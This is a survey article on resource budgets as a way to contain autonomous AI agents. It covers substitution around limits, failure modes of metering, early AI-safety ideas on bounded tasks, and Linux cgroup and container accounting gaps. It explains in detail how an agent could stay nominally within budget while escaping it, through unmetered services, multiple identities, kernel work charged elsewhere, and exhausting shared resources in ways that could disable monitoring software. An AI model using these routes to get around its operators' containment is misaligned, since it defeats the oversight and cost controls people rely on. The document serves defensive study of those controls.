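# Multi-dimensional resource budgets as containment for autonomous agents

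## What a resource budget is and how use moves around a limit

A resource budget is a list of limits on what an autonomous agent may use during a task. A budget might allow 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, which providers usually bill by), ten minutes of processor time and five dollars' worth of outside services. Each quantity is a measure, or dimension, and a budget with several of them is multi-dimensional. Operating systems, cloud providers and blockchains limited programs this way before anyone applied the idea to AI agents. The usual reason to limit agents is financial, since an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. Writers on AI safety have also seen resource limits as a form of containment, a way to restrict what a system can do whatever its goals are.

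An agent can usually do a piece of work in more than one way. If it runs short of tokens, it can write a program and let the processor do the job, and if it runs short of processor time, it can send the job to somebody else's server. Doing the same work with a different resource when one becomes limited or costly is called substitution. It does little harm if the budget also counts the replacement resource. Otherwise, the agent may stay within its budget and still be able to do almost as much as it could without one.

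### Agents, ceilings and meters

The classification scheme *ASTELD* (2026) defines an autonomous AI agent as software that is controlled by a large language model, keeps its state between interactions, plans several steps toward a user's goal, calls outside tools to carry them out, and acts without a person approving each step. Because no one approves each step, a budget has to work unattended. The agent consumes resources through its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, treats them as defining the agent's action space, the set of actions it can take. Nearly every action in that set uses some resource.

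*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) defines the budget formally. Let bᵢ be the limit on measure i and cᵢ(t) the agent's consumption of it up to time t. The agent is within budget when cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every i. The paper's sample budget has 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside software, 10 rounds of work and $5.00 of external cost. Because the condition must hold for every i, the agent cannot trade one measure against another. An agent that has used its 100,000 tokens must stop even if it has spent only $0.40.

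A ceiling here means a hard limit, one that stops or refuses further use. Ye and Tan suggest a warning once any measure passes 80% of its limit, and they also recommend telling the agent how much it has left so that it can economise, but neither step limits use by itself. They cite earlier experiments in which models often overran a token budget stated in their instructions when the budget was tight. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave agents a budget of 5 million tokens and a tool for checking the balance, and told them clearly that the run would end when the tokens ran out. Of 60 runs, 21 ended at the ceiling, and in eight of those the agent had not yet delivered its required output. The agents in those 21 runs reached the limit despite knowing about it, so the hard stop was what kept their consumption down.

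Every hard ceiling needs a meter, a mechanism that counts use of one measure. An agent that could edit its own meter would have no ceiling, so designers put the meter out of the agent's reach. In the system described in *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), all model calls and tool calls pass through a gateway that the operator controls, and the platform holds the passwords and keys that the agent would need to go around it. This is a mediated interface, a set of operations that are the agent's only way to act, so every use can be checked and counted. The system keeps the token count separate from its limits on the number of calls, the length of each call and the size of what a tool sends back, because a tool can run without using any tokens until the model reads the result. The system's guarantees rest on the explicit assumption that nothing gets past the gateway.

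Besides metering use, a system has to attribute it, which means deciding whose budget to charge. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, a runtime system for agents, charges each use to the process that acted and to every process above it in the chain that launched it, so that an agent cannot avoid its limit by launching a helper. Zhang also cautions that a budget only limits how much permitted work may run, and that permission needs a separate check. For example, an agent with a budget of one outgoing email could still send an email it shouldn't.

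Caps on total use also differ from caps on rate. A limit of r units an hour allows r × T units in T hours, so total use is unbounded unless something limits T. Ye and Tan repeat a story from another source about two agents that were stuck for eleven days in a loop of mutual clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. If the story is right, they spent about three dollars a minute on average, a rate that many operators would have allowed. A cap on the total doesn't limit how fast the agent uses it, so the agent can use it all in the first minute, before anyone has looked. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared had at least partial rate limiting, but none had a budget in money.

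### One job, three routes

Suppose an agent has to sort many customer complaints by topic, in batches that each count as one unit of work. For each batch, the agent can have the language model read the complaints, which uses 2,000 tokens; run a sorting program on the local machine, which uses 4 CPU-seconds (a CPU-second is one processor core working for one second); or send the batch to an outside service in a single call. The operator has limited tokens and processor time but has not thought about calls.

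| Route | Cost of one unit | Ceiling | Units the ceiling allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens | 500 |
| Local program | 4 CPU-seconds | 1,000 CPU-seconds | 250 |
| Outside service | 1 call | none | no limit |

The two ceilings allow 500 + 250 = 750 units between them, which is probably the total the operator has in mind. But calls are an uncounted measure, a resource that helps the agent do its work but that the budget doesn't meter, so the true total has no bound. Lowering the existing ceilings doesn't help. If the operator halves the token ceiling, the agent loses 250 units on the token route but can replace them with 250 more calls. Capping calls at 100 limits the total to 850 units, and halving the token ceiling then reduces that total by 250.

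Suppose the resources are substitutes, so the agent can do the same work by any of several routes. If route i uses aᵢ of its own resource per unit of work, and that resource has a ceiling of bᵢ, the route allows at most bᵢ/aᵢ units. The agent can use all the routes, so the most work it can do is the sum b₁/a₁ + b₂/a₂ + … over every route. If any route has no ceiling, its term and the sum are both infinite, so limiting the total work requires a ceiling on every route.

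Containment is easier when every route needs the same resource, because one ceiling on that resource is then enough to limit the total. Resources that a job needs together are called complements. Suppose the model must use at least 200 tokens to start any unit, however the work is then done. A million tokens will start at most 5,000 units, even if nobody counts the calls. The resulting limit may be loose, as 5,000 is here. With all three ceilings also in place, the total falls to 815, because the 350 units that go through the local program and the outside service now use 70,000 tokens between them.

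The figure of 200 tokens per unit assumes that the model starts each unit separately. An agent that can write code can instead use a few thousand tokens to write a script that loops through ten thousand calls without using any more tokens. The number of tokens per unit then falls toward zero, and the bound of 5,000 no longer holds.

Sonthalia and colleagues built their benchmark to see how well agents can do this. They gave each agent between 2.6 and 5.6 million items to label, ten hours, one graphics processor and the 5 million tokens already mentioned. In the smallest of the three jobs, judging whether products matched shoppers' searches, that came to about two tokens per item, far too few for the model to read each one. The agents had to build a labeler that needed fewer tokens, such as a set of rules or a small trained model, and it almost always ran without using any of the main model's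 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved the best result on that job, at a reported cost of $26.28. Having the same model read every item would have cost an estimated $17,273, and the cheaper method kept about 82% of the quality score.

The agents were doing as they were told, so none of this was evasion. In 48 of the 60 runs, they scored clearly below what the same model achieves when it reads items one at a time. Still, the best runs show that the number of tokens used per unit of work can fall by a factor of several hundred. How much work a token ceiling allows depends on aᵢ, which is determined by the agent's method and falls as the method improves. An operator who bases a ceiling on the average token use of past work will therefore set it too high for an agent that has found a method that uses fewer tokens. The limit on local computation did hold in these runs, because the clock and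 the hardware were fixed.

### Five ways a limit fails

Leaving a resource out is only one of the mistakes open to whoever sets a budget. A limit can fail through:

- an uncounted measure, where a resource that does useful work for the agent has no meter and so, in effect, an infinite ceiling;
- wrong attribution, where the meter counts correctly and charges the use to some other program, customer or agent;
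- wrong measurement, where the charge goes to the right account in the wrong amount, for example because a fixed price no longer matches the real cost;
- many identities, where the ceiling applies to each account or session, so that an agent able to open ten of them has ten times the budget;
- late enforcement, where the meter learns of the use only afterwards, and consumption has passed the ceiling by the time anything stops it.

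Late enforcement is less serious than failing to count a resource at all, because only with late enforcement can the possible excess be calculated in advance. This excess, called overshoot, is what an agent consumes beyond a ceiling before enforcement takes effect, and it is modest when the agent makes its calls one after another. *Token Budgets* (2026) tested LiteLLM, a gateway between agents and model providers that can record a call's cost only after the call returns. On average, the overshoot equalled the price of the single call that crossed the line. An agent with fifty calls in progress at once could overshoot by fifty times as much.

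### Bounded tasks in early AI safety writing

A resource ceiling is appealing for safety because it can be enforced without understanding the agent's goals. A meter that cuts an agent off at a million tokens works the same way whether the agent is helpful, confused or deceptive. Most other approaches to alignment require someone to specify the right goals for a system or find out what goals it has, and both are hard. The forum essay *Bounded AI might be viable* expresses a similar hope, that people might be able to keep a system's impact reliably bounded and interruptible even while the system schemes against them. A budget limits consumption, which is easier to measure than impact but only loosely related to it.

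The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed limits of this sort in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), his chapter on control separates capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. One form of capability control is "stunting", which means running the AI on slow hardware or giving it less memory or data. Bostrom argued that too much stunting leaves ordinary dumb software, while too little leaves a system able to overcome the handicap. Slow hardware also limits only the rate of computation, so a system that runs for long enough can still complete the same computation. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, adds the worry that such controls only delay the problem until someone else builds an AI without them. The notes allow, however,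 that a restricted system might be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one, or might help to reach a safer position.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, wanted the AI's goal itself to limit its use of resources. He published much of this work on the alignment wiki Arbital, where the page *Task AGI* describes a general AI that carries out orders of limited scope rather than pursuing long-term aims of its own. Each order can be achieved with a bounded amount of effort and resources. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI that people could safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. Such a system should not want to control more resources than the painting requires, and it should ask before acquiring any new ones. According to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, the main obstacle is that greater material and mental power helps with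 almost any goal, so the pull toward acquiring it would appear throughout the system and need countering everywhere.

A goal that seems bounded in space, time and effort can still fail to limit an agent's effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The broomstick's goal is worth 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. To maximise expected value, the broomstick must maximise the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the broomstick's camera or memory might be faulty. Adding another bucket always raises it very slightly, so there is always a better plan that takes more effort, and the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods.

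Arbital suggests having the broomstick accept any plan whose expected value reaches some threshold, say 0.95, and then stop. But flooding the workshop would also meet that threshold, and Yudkowsky points out that a system that accepts any good-enough plan might also approve of rewriting itself into a maximiser. He left the design of an agent that doesn't try too hard as an open problem. Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher, replied that he would rather have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the system learn from the rejections.

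A hard ceiling of twenty buckets would stop the broomstick without anyone settling that argument. But the broomstick's goal would be unchanged, and under that goal a little more certainty is always worth having, so it would still have reason to fetch water from an unmetered hose. A broomstick satisfied with 95% certainty would have no reason to look for the hose. The forum proposal *The advantage of not being open-ended* combines a finite budget of some resource, such as time, with a test by which the computer can always tell whether its solution is good enough.

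## Linux control groups: charging work to the program that caused it

In the 1990s, operating systems divided a computer's resources among processes. A process is a running program with its own protected memory, so the system charged resource use to the same unit that it protected, although one unit does not always suit both purposes. *Resource containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) describes a web server that handles thousands of connections inside one process. The system treated them all as a single activity, so it could not favour one client over another or stop a hostile client from using up the whole server. Much of the work also took place in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles networking and disks for programs. The server could not control how the kernel divided that work among its clients.

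To fix this, they gave each activity, such as serving one client, its own account, called a resource container. The kernel charged that account for all work on the activity, whether done by the program or by the kernel itself. They built a prototype by modifying the Digital UNIX operating system.

### How control groups work

Linux limits programs through control groups, or cgroups, which are sets of processes that the kernel meters and limits together. Software such as Docker uses them to run containers, which are packaged programs that share one kernel but are otherwise kept apart. (These containers are unrelated to the resource containers of 1999.) According to the official documentation, *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the groups form a tree and every process belongs to exactly one of them. A new process starts in its parent's group, so any helper program an agent launches automatically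 counts against the agent's limits.

Each resource has its own controller, which meters it and applies the limits. The processor limit has two parts, a quota and a period, both in microseconds. A quota of 50,000 in each period of 100,000 lets the group run for 50 milliseconds out of every 100, or half of one core. If the group has two processes running at once on different cores, they use up the quota in 25 milliseconds, and the kernel pauses both until the next period. This caps the rate of use, so over a day the group can still use twelve core-hours. At the hard memory limit, the kernel first tries to free some of the group's memory and, if that fails, kills a process in the group. Disk limits delay reads and writes, and another controller caps the number of processes.

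A group lower in the tree cannot override a limit set above it. Suppose an operator limits a parent group to 0.5 cores and each of its two children to 0.4. Either child can use 0.4 cores when the other is idle, but together they never get more than 0.5. An operator can let an untrusted program create and manage groups within one part of the tree, because the program can't move its processes out of that part.

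All of this depends on the operator enabling the right controllers. None is enabled by default, and a limit starts at "max", which means no limit. Graphics card memory, for example, has a separate controller from ordinary memory, so an operator who limits only ordinary memory leaves the card's memory uncounted.

### Memory and disk writes without a clear owner

Even with every controller on, the kernel needs a rule for deciding which group used a resource. It charges an area of memory to the group that first uses it until the system releases that area, even if the process responsible has since moved to another group. When several groups use the same area, the choice of which one to charge is, in Heo's word, "in-deterministic". If two agents read the same two-gigabyte file, one of them may be charged for the whole copy that the kernel keeps in memory. Their combined total is still correct,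 so a limit on a parent group of both agents still works, but a limit on either agent alone may be too strict or too loose.

Disk writes are harder to attribute because they happen late. When a program saves a file, the kernel usually keeps the new data in memory and copies it to disk afterwards. The kernel does this copying itself, so it has to trace the data back to a group. Linux can do this on five filesystems (ext2, ext4, btrfs, f2fs and xfs). On any other, it charges the delayed writes to the root group at the top of the tree, which has no limits, so even a strict disk limit on a container doesn't restrict them.

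The second version of control groups added this tracing. The first version allowed a separate tree for each resource, which made it hard for controllers to work together. The second version has a single tree, so the memory controller can identify the group that changed the data and the disk controller can charge that group for the write. The kernel can still charge the wrong group, because it assigns each file to only one group at a time. Heo warns that when several groups write to the same file at once, the kernel is likely to attribute a significant portion of the traffic wrongly.

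### Work done on a container's behalf

A child process inherits a container's limits only if the container starts it. In *Houdini's Escape*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2019) studied work that a container causes but something else carries out, and found four places where that work was not charged to the container.

| Work that a container causes | Where Linux put the charge |
|---|---|
| A new program that the kernel starts in response | The root group |
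| Jobs that the kernel's own threads carry out | The root group |
| Jobs that a system service carries out, such as logging | The service's group |
| Handling interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work | No group |

They measured the effect on a 12-core desktop computer and a 36-core Amazon server, using containers without administrator rights. In the worst case on the Amazon server, a container limited to a tenth of one core caused about 19 cores' worth of work. That was 192 times what its meter recorded, and the highest ratio on the desktop was 207. On the desktop, the extra work cut a neighbouring container's scores on processor and memory tests by about 95%, and by almost as much when the neighbour had a different core to itself. Most of the other cases were much milder. In one, the container caused about three times the work its limit allowed.

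Adding a limit on the number of processes did not solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues capped the container at 50 processes, the ratio was still 98 on the desktop and 144 on the Amazon server. The processor meter had counted the container's own work correctly throughout, but most of the work the container caused was charged elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues suggested placing each program the kernel starts in the control group of the container that caused it to start. Kernel threads and system services are more difficult because they work for many groups in turn and cannot join just one. The kernel would have to track each piece of work separately. An earlier system called Iron does this for network packets, but extending it to the rest of the kernel would take a lot of development and slow the machine down.

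In some cases it isn't clear who should be charged. The host computer may log a container's activity for its own purposes, and Gao and colleagues thought it wrong to charge the container for that. A container can also make a small request that causes the kernel to finish work other containers had left pending. If the kernel charges those containers, the one that made the request is charged nothing, but charging it for everyone's work would also be unfair. Gao and colleagues suggested restricting how often a container may make such requests, which limits the damage without settling who should be charged.

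### Comparing a machine's total use with its limits

Gao and colleagues found these cases by hand. A later project, *TORPEDO* (McDonough, Gao and colleagues, 2022), searched for them automatically, using a test that does not depend on knowing how the work escapes. Let R be the total use of a resource on the machine, let Aᵢ be the amount allocated to container i, and let ε be a small allowance for the system's ordinary overhead. If the limits hold, then

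R ≤ A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ + ε.

Suppose three containers are each limited to one core and the allowance is 0.2 cores. If the machine is using 4.5 cores, at least 1.3 cores' worth of work has escaped the limits.

TORPEDO is a fuzzer, a program that tests software with huge numbers of partly random inputs. Its inputs are sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It ran these sequences in three containers at a time, in five-second rounds, and kept altering the ones that widened the gap between the machine's total use and the containers' allocations. It rediscovered all the previously known problems and found three new ones. In the worst new case, the machine did about 120 times as much work as the container's meter showed. In another, the extra work came when the system cleaned up after a container whose processes had already ended, so limits on those processes had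 no effect.

The search also found a crash in gVisor and excessive logging in crun, two programs for running containers, and their developers quickly fixed both problems. gVisor, which handles many system calls itself in an extra layer between the container and the kernel, had fewer accounting problems than the other systems tested. McDonough and colleagues tested only processor use, although the same comparison could be made for memory or disk traffic.

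The test can miss work that fits within an unused allowance. If a container may use one core, uses 0.1 itself and causes another 0.7 elsewhere, the total of 0.8 is still below its allocation. An operator can catch this by comparing the machine's total use with the sum of the containers' meters, which differ here by 0.7 cores. Neither comparison reveals work charged to the wrong container, because the sum is the same, and neither includes work that an agent sends to an outside service.

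### Charging for kernel work afterwards

Kernel work can escape a limit even when no one is attacking the system. In July 2021 Hao Lee, who was running a modified kernel, asked on the Linux mailing list for a way to charge processor time to a group other than the one doing the work. The memory controller could already do this for memory. Lee (2021) explained that kernel workers were freeing memory for groups that had run short, and that under heavy memory pressure this took processor time from the whole system. Heo (2021) agreed that Linux needed a similar mechanism for processor time.

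Jordan (2021), in *Remote charging in the CPU controller*, told a conference of kernel developers that busy kernel threads generally escaped the processor limits of the groups they worked for. Jordan's examples included freeing memory, processing incoming network packets, and large jobs that the kernel splits among several threads. To fix this, a prototype described on LWN, a Linux news site, ran each thread inside the group it was working for. Moving a thread between groups took about a microsecond on average, so the move was worthwhile only for jobs that lasted much longer than that.

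Jordan saw two further obstacles. The kernel must spend time on an incoming packet before it can tell which group the packet is for. Freeing memory and receiving packets are also urgent, so the kernel shouldn't pause them because one group has used up its quota. Jordan proposed doing the work immediately and recording it as a debt, which would later count against the group's quota or be cancelled by the kernel. Jordan (2022) followed with a set of patches. This scheme charges the right group, but late, so the group can exceed its limit in the meantime. Work whose debt the kernel cancels is in effect unlimited. The processor statistics listed in the current documentation do not include such a debt.

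### Interrupts and noisy neighbours

In 2025, a group's meter could still miss time spent handling interrupts. Shao (2025), in *[PATCH v9 1/2] sched*, described a service that seemed to have spare processor time but could not take on more work. In a demonstration, the group's meter showed about 55% of a core in use, while the core was 100% busy. Interrupt handling accounted for nearly all of the difference. Like TORPEDO, Shao found the missing work by comparing a group's figure with the hardware's.

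The gap came from a kernel option that measures interrupt time separately. Normally, the kernel charges an interrupt to whichever program was running, even if that program had nothing to do with it. When the option is on, the kernel doesn't charge the time to any group. In both cases, it doesn't identify the program that caused the interrupt. Shao wanted to add the time back to the interrupted group's figure, since the group can't make progress while the processor is handling the interrupt. Another developer, Michal Koutný, objected that this would defeat the purpose of the option and suggested reporting interrupt time as a separate number. Shao (2025) welcomed the idea, but a list of the reported fields in a message from Koutný (2026), more than a year later, did not include that number. Linux does report how much interrupts delay a group, but this measurement doesn't impose a limit.

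A related problem is finding out which container is slowing down another. Linux's standard measurements show that a container waited for a processor, but not which group was using it. *SchedBlame* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2026) presents a tool that tracks this by monitoring when the kernel switches between processes. Whenever a container is ready to run on a core that another group is using, the tool charges the time to that group. It also separates waiting caused by neighbours from waiting the container caused itself. Suppose a container ran for 400 milliseconds, waited 100 behind its own processes and 300 behind other groups, and spent 200 paused by its own quota. Other groups would then account for 30% of the 1,000-millisecond total.

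On a 96-core machine with 84 containers, the tool used 6% of one core and reduced a database's throughput by about 1%, so an operator can leave it running continuously. Li and colleagues have not yet measured its accuracy, but they list its known errors. The most serious is that when a limit on a parent group pauses a container, the tool may attribute the pause to neighbouring containers. The tool also reports the group that ran, which may not be the group that caused the work. If a kernel thread is working for a container, the tool would attribute that work to the root group, as the kernel's own accounting does.

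### One limit for an agent's many tools

AI coding agents usually work inside containers, and *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) measured how well container limits suit them. The study recorded 144 software tasks, using either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or the open model GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent program itself needed a steady amount of memory, about 185 megabytes. Most of the variation came from its tools, especially software tests, which could push memory use up to several gigabytes for a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times the average of 264.

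No single memory limit suits such a task. If the operator sets the limit near the peak, more than 90% of the allowance goes unused most of the time. If the limit is near the average, the kernel may kill the agent mid-test, and the agent loses everything it has worked out so far. Past use is also a poor guide. Peak memory varied twentyfold between tasks, and three runs of the same task took between 222 and 402 seconds and produced different solutions.

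Zheng and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own control group under the agent's. The kernel can then slow down a call that uses too much memory, such as a test, without slowing the agent, while the parent group's limit still covers everything. The agent can declare in advance what a call will need and try another approach if it runs short. In an early trial with several agents competing for memory, the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority agent's operations fell by 29%. The container had been too large a unit to charge for resource use, as the web server's process was in *Resource containers*.

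Control groups cover only activity on the local machine. In the runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model ran on a cloud provider's servers, so control groups on the test machine could not count the computation behind the agent's decisions.

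## Kernel objects that no quota counts

Even on the local machine, control groups limit only resources that have a controller. Processor time, memory and disk traffic are the obvious ones, but programs also use up things that exist only as entries in the kernel's tables. One example is the process ID, the number the kernel gives each running process. A machine has a limited supply of these numbers, and when they run out nobody can start a program, however much memory is free.

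### When a resource needs its own ceiling

Linux has a separate controller to limit the number of processes. Heo justifies it on the grounds that a group can run out of them "in ways which other controllers cannot prevent". Heo's example is a fork bomb, a program that only starts copies of itself. Each copy is so small that the group is likely to run out of processes before it reaches its memory limit. An older page in the Linux kernel documentation, *Process Number Controller*, makes the same argument and calls process IDs "a fundamental resource".

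Every process uses memory, so a ceiling on memory also limits the number of processes. Any resource needs its own ceiling if the existing ceilings would still let an agent use more of it than the operator can spare.

Suppose an idle process needs 20 kilobytes of memory and an agent may use one gigabyte. That is enough memory for 50,000 processes, so on a machine with 32,000 process IDs, the agent could use up the IDs before reaching its memory ceiling. Lowering the ceiling enough to hold the agent to 1,000 processes would leave it 20 megabytes, too little for most useful programs. If every process needed at least a megabyte, the original ceiling would already limit the agent to 1,000.

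Disk quotas are an older case. A filesystem keeps a record called an inode for every file, including empty ones, and many filesystems have a fixed number of inodes. With a limit on disk space alone, a program could create empty files until nobody else could create any. Some quota systems therefore limit inodes as well as bytes. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting both limits on XFS, a common Linux filesystem, to confine untrusted programs.

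Kernel developers have kept adding controllers, but someone has to notice a resource before a controller can limit it. One newer controller limits the number of handles and objects that a group may hold on certain fast network cards. Another, called "misc", covers quantities that don't fit anywhere else. A developer can add a resource to it by naming the resource in the source code and declaring how much of it the machine has.

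### A thousand shared resources

In *Demons in the Shared Kernel*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how many abstract resources the kernel leaves uncounted. Abstract resources are variables and data structures inside the kernel that programs need and can use up, as opposed to physical resources such as memory. Of the 13 control groups that Linux then offered, 12 covered physical resources. The other limited the number of processes, but it was incomplete because a container could cause the kernel to start threads that took process IDs without counting against the container.

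The main example is the number of open files. Linux sets a fixed limit for the whole machine, and no control group divides it between containers. Starting a program or opening a network connection also counts toward the limit, because Linux treats so many things as files. In a test, one container used up the whole allowance within seconds. A second container could then no longer run a command, although it still had plenty of processor time and memory.

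To find other cases, the researchers wrote a program that searched the Linux source code for two signs of a shared resource. One was a setting that the kernel compares with a running total, because such a setting is often a machine-wide limit. The other was a variable that the kernel protects against simultaneous changes, which suggests that several programs use it. The search found 1,844 resources that a container could reach under Docker's default restrictions. Of these, 342 already had a limit for each user or a separate copy for each container, and manual inspection showed that another 492 were not quantities that could run out, which left 1,010. The researchers' test programs could repeatedly consume 501 of these. They could not test 92 others, which belonged to drivers for hardware they didn't have.

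Neither 1,010 nor 501 is a count of dangerous resources, because a program may be able to use a resource repeatedly without exhausting it, and exhausting it may not harm anyone. Yang and colleagues measured the harm for only seven, which they chose because they already knew the effects of exhausting them. They rented servers from four cloud providers and ran two containers on each, one that used up the resource and one that ran a normal workload.

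| Shared resource | Clouds affected | Effect on the other container |
|---|---|---|
| Process IDs | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Could not start processes |
| Space for data waiting to go to disk | Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba | Disk performance fell by more than 90% |
| Inodes | Alibaba | Could not create files |
| Open files | All four | Could not open files or start programs |
| Pseudo-terminals, which remote logins need | All four | Could not accept new logins |
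| Tracked network connections | All four | Lost network packets at random |
| Randomness collected by the kernel | Microsoft, Alibaba | Had to wait for random numbers |

All four providers confirmed the problems. Public clouds usually put different customers' containers in separate virtual machines, so the main risk is to containers that belong to the same customer. An operator who runs several agents in containers on one server would face this risk.

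An agent that stays within every limit in its budget can still use these gaps to stop other programs on the machine. On the researchers' own computer, even the administrator's programs could no longer open files, so software for monitoring an agent might fail too. Most of the gaps don't help an agent do more work, since it gains little from holding a million files open.

### Why nobody meters them all

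Yang and colleagues concluded that listing every abstract resource is impractical. There are only a few physical resources, but the kernel has hundreds of thousands of variables and data structures, and no document lists the ones that containers share. Developers who add a feature tend to think about how much memory it uses and much less about the shared tables it fills. The list would therefore keep changing. Metering everything on it would also require large changes to the kernel and slow the machine down.

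A partial list is still useful. On the FreeBSD operating system, the researchers picked five shared resources by hand. Three of them (open files, process IDs and pseudo-terminals) already had a limit for each container, but the other two did not, and one container could exhaust them. For Linux, the researchers suggested at least monitoring the most sensitive resources, such as open files and inodes. Yu and colleagues describe a later defence that meters and limits abstract resources through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel without changing its code. They too warn that monitoring too many resources slows the machine, and recommend choosing the sensitive ones.

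Developers can sometimes remove a shortage instead of metering the resource. Linux 5.10 began drawing random numbers from a source that doesn't run out, so programs no longer had to wait for them.

### Sharing less of the kernel

An operator who can't meter everything that programs share can reduce what they share by running them in separate virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel. It has its own process IDs and count of open files, so a program that uses them up disables only the virtual machine it is in. Yang and colleagues recommended virtual machines for applications where security is critical, although containers start faster and use hardware more efficiently.

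gVisor is a compromise between the two, because it handles many of a container's system calls itself. Of the seven resources in the table, a container inside gVisor could still exhaust two on the host: open files and tracked network connections. It has to pass some file and network operations to the host's kernel, where they count toward the machine-wide totals.

Virtual machines have the same problem. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks are Forwarded*, tested Kata Containers, which Alibaba uses, and Firecracker, which Amazon uses. Both systems run each container inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel, but the host still handles much of the work of reading files, writing to disk and sending network packets. On a test computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, one container could fill the host's space for data waiting to be written to disk, which cut a neighbour's disk performance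 by 93.4% under Kata and 86.7% under Firecracker. Ten containers could fill the host's table of network connections, and a neighbour then lost more than half of its packets.

Kernel threads that served the virtual machines also belonged to the root control group, outside the containers' limits. Through one of these threads, ten Firecracker containers reduced a neighbour's processor performance by 75%, while one container reduced it by 3.3%. Larger machines were somewhat harder to overload. On rented servers with 192 gigabytes of memory, filling the space for waiting data took at least two containers. Ordinary virtual machines, tested on the researchers' own computer, were also vulnerable to the disk and network problems.

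Even so, separate kernels make the list of things to meter much shorter. In the part of Kata that shares files with the host, Xiao and colleagues found 25 routes by which an operation inside the virtual machine led to a system call outside it. Their test programs may have missed some, but people can check a list of 25 by hand. To address these gaps, an operator can limit the speed of each virtual disk and network card, as Firecracker allows, and move the host's threads into the control group of the container they serve. Special network hardware can bypass the host's kernel, at extra cost.

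### A narrow interface without meters

WebAssembly, a format for portable programs, gives a program even less direct access to the host, because the program cannot make system calls. It runs inside another program, called a runtime, and can reach files or the network only through functions that the runtime supplies. In principle, the runtime could count every use of those functions.

Neither Wasmtime nor Wasmer, the two popular runtimes that Yu and colleagues studied, limited how much disk activity a program could cause. A program in Wasmtime that repeatedly created and deleted files used only about 4% of the processor, but it cut other programs' disk read speed from 456 to 6.5 megabytes a second and their write speed from 237.5 to 4.1. Wasmtime can count the instructions a program executes, which it calls "fuel", and stop the program at a threshold, but that count does not measure the disk's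 work.

The processors were also busier than the program's own figure indicated. They were idle only about 85% of the time, leaving roughly 11 percentage points that the program's meter did not count. Part of that gap may be time spent waiting for the disk, which monitoring tools often report separately from idle time. The test computer had a mechanical hard disk, which is slow at handling many small operations, so the slowdown might be smaller on faster storage.

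An operator can put the whole runtime in a control group, but Yu and colleagues expect limits on processor time, threads and bandwidth to leave some of these problems in place. They suggest also limiting how often a program may make the system calls that cause the problems. Blocking those calls outright isn't practical, because ordinary programs need them to save files. A reasonable rate differs between applications, so someone who knows the application has to set it.

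### Resources that outlast their meter

A resource can also be counted at first and later go uncounted. *Losing the Beat* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when containers share a namespace. A namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own set of certain resources, such as process IDs, network devices or shared memory. A container's namespaces determine which resources it can see, and its control group determines how much it can use. Normally the kernel removes both when the container ends.

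A namespace shared by two containers lasts until both have ended. If the first container creates 500 megabytes of shared memory, the kernel charges that memory to the container's control group. When the first container ends, its control group and the charge disappear, but the memory remains in the namespace. The second container can keep using it without being charged. In a test, memory left behind this way used up all of a machine's 8 gigabytes of RAM in about 23 seconds.

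All four container tools the researchers tested (Docker, Podman, Pouch and Kubernetes) had this problem. Sharing a namespace is also common. Of the 824,353 projects the researchers found on GitHub that could run in containers, about 16% called for shared namespaces, often to simplify network settings or to let programs exchange data quickly.

When only containers share the namespace, an operator can put their control groups under a common parent with its own limit. The parent outlives each container and keeps the charge. This doesn't work if a container shares a namespace with the host, because their only common parent is the root group, which has no limits.

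Li and colleagues modified the kernel to label each resource with the control group responsible for it. When a container ends, the charge for any remaining resources moves to a reserve group with its own limit. If another container then uses one of these resources, the charge moves to that container, unless this would take it over its limit, in which case the kernel releases the resource. In tests, total use stayed within the permitted limits. The change slowed standard benchmarks by less than 0.5% on average and added about 42 milliseconds to application startup time under Kubernetes.

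## Cloud customers who moved use to what was not billed

Cloud providers rent out shares of their computers and bill customers for their metered use. Customers can therefore save money through useful work that the meters don't record. Some customers save by ordinary thrift, such as picking the cheaper of two services at the advertised prices. Others have hidden their use from the meter, opened accounts under false names or slowed down a stranger's program to speed up their own. An agent's budget has to hold in both cases, because an agent that is only trying to save its operator money can find the same gaps as someone who means to cheat.

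### Processor time measured by sampling

For decades most operating systems measured processor time by sampling. A clock interrupted the processor every few milliseconds, and at each interruption, called a tick, the system charged the whole interval since the last tick to whichever program was running. This method takes little computation and is usually fair over time. A program that uses 30% of the processor will be running at about 30% of the ticks, so overcharges and undercharges cancel out.

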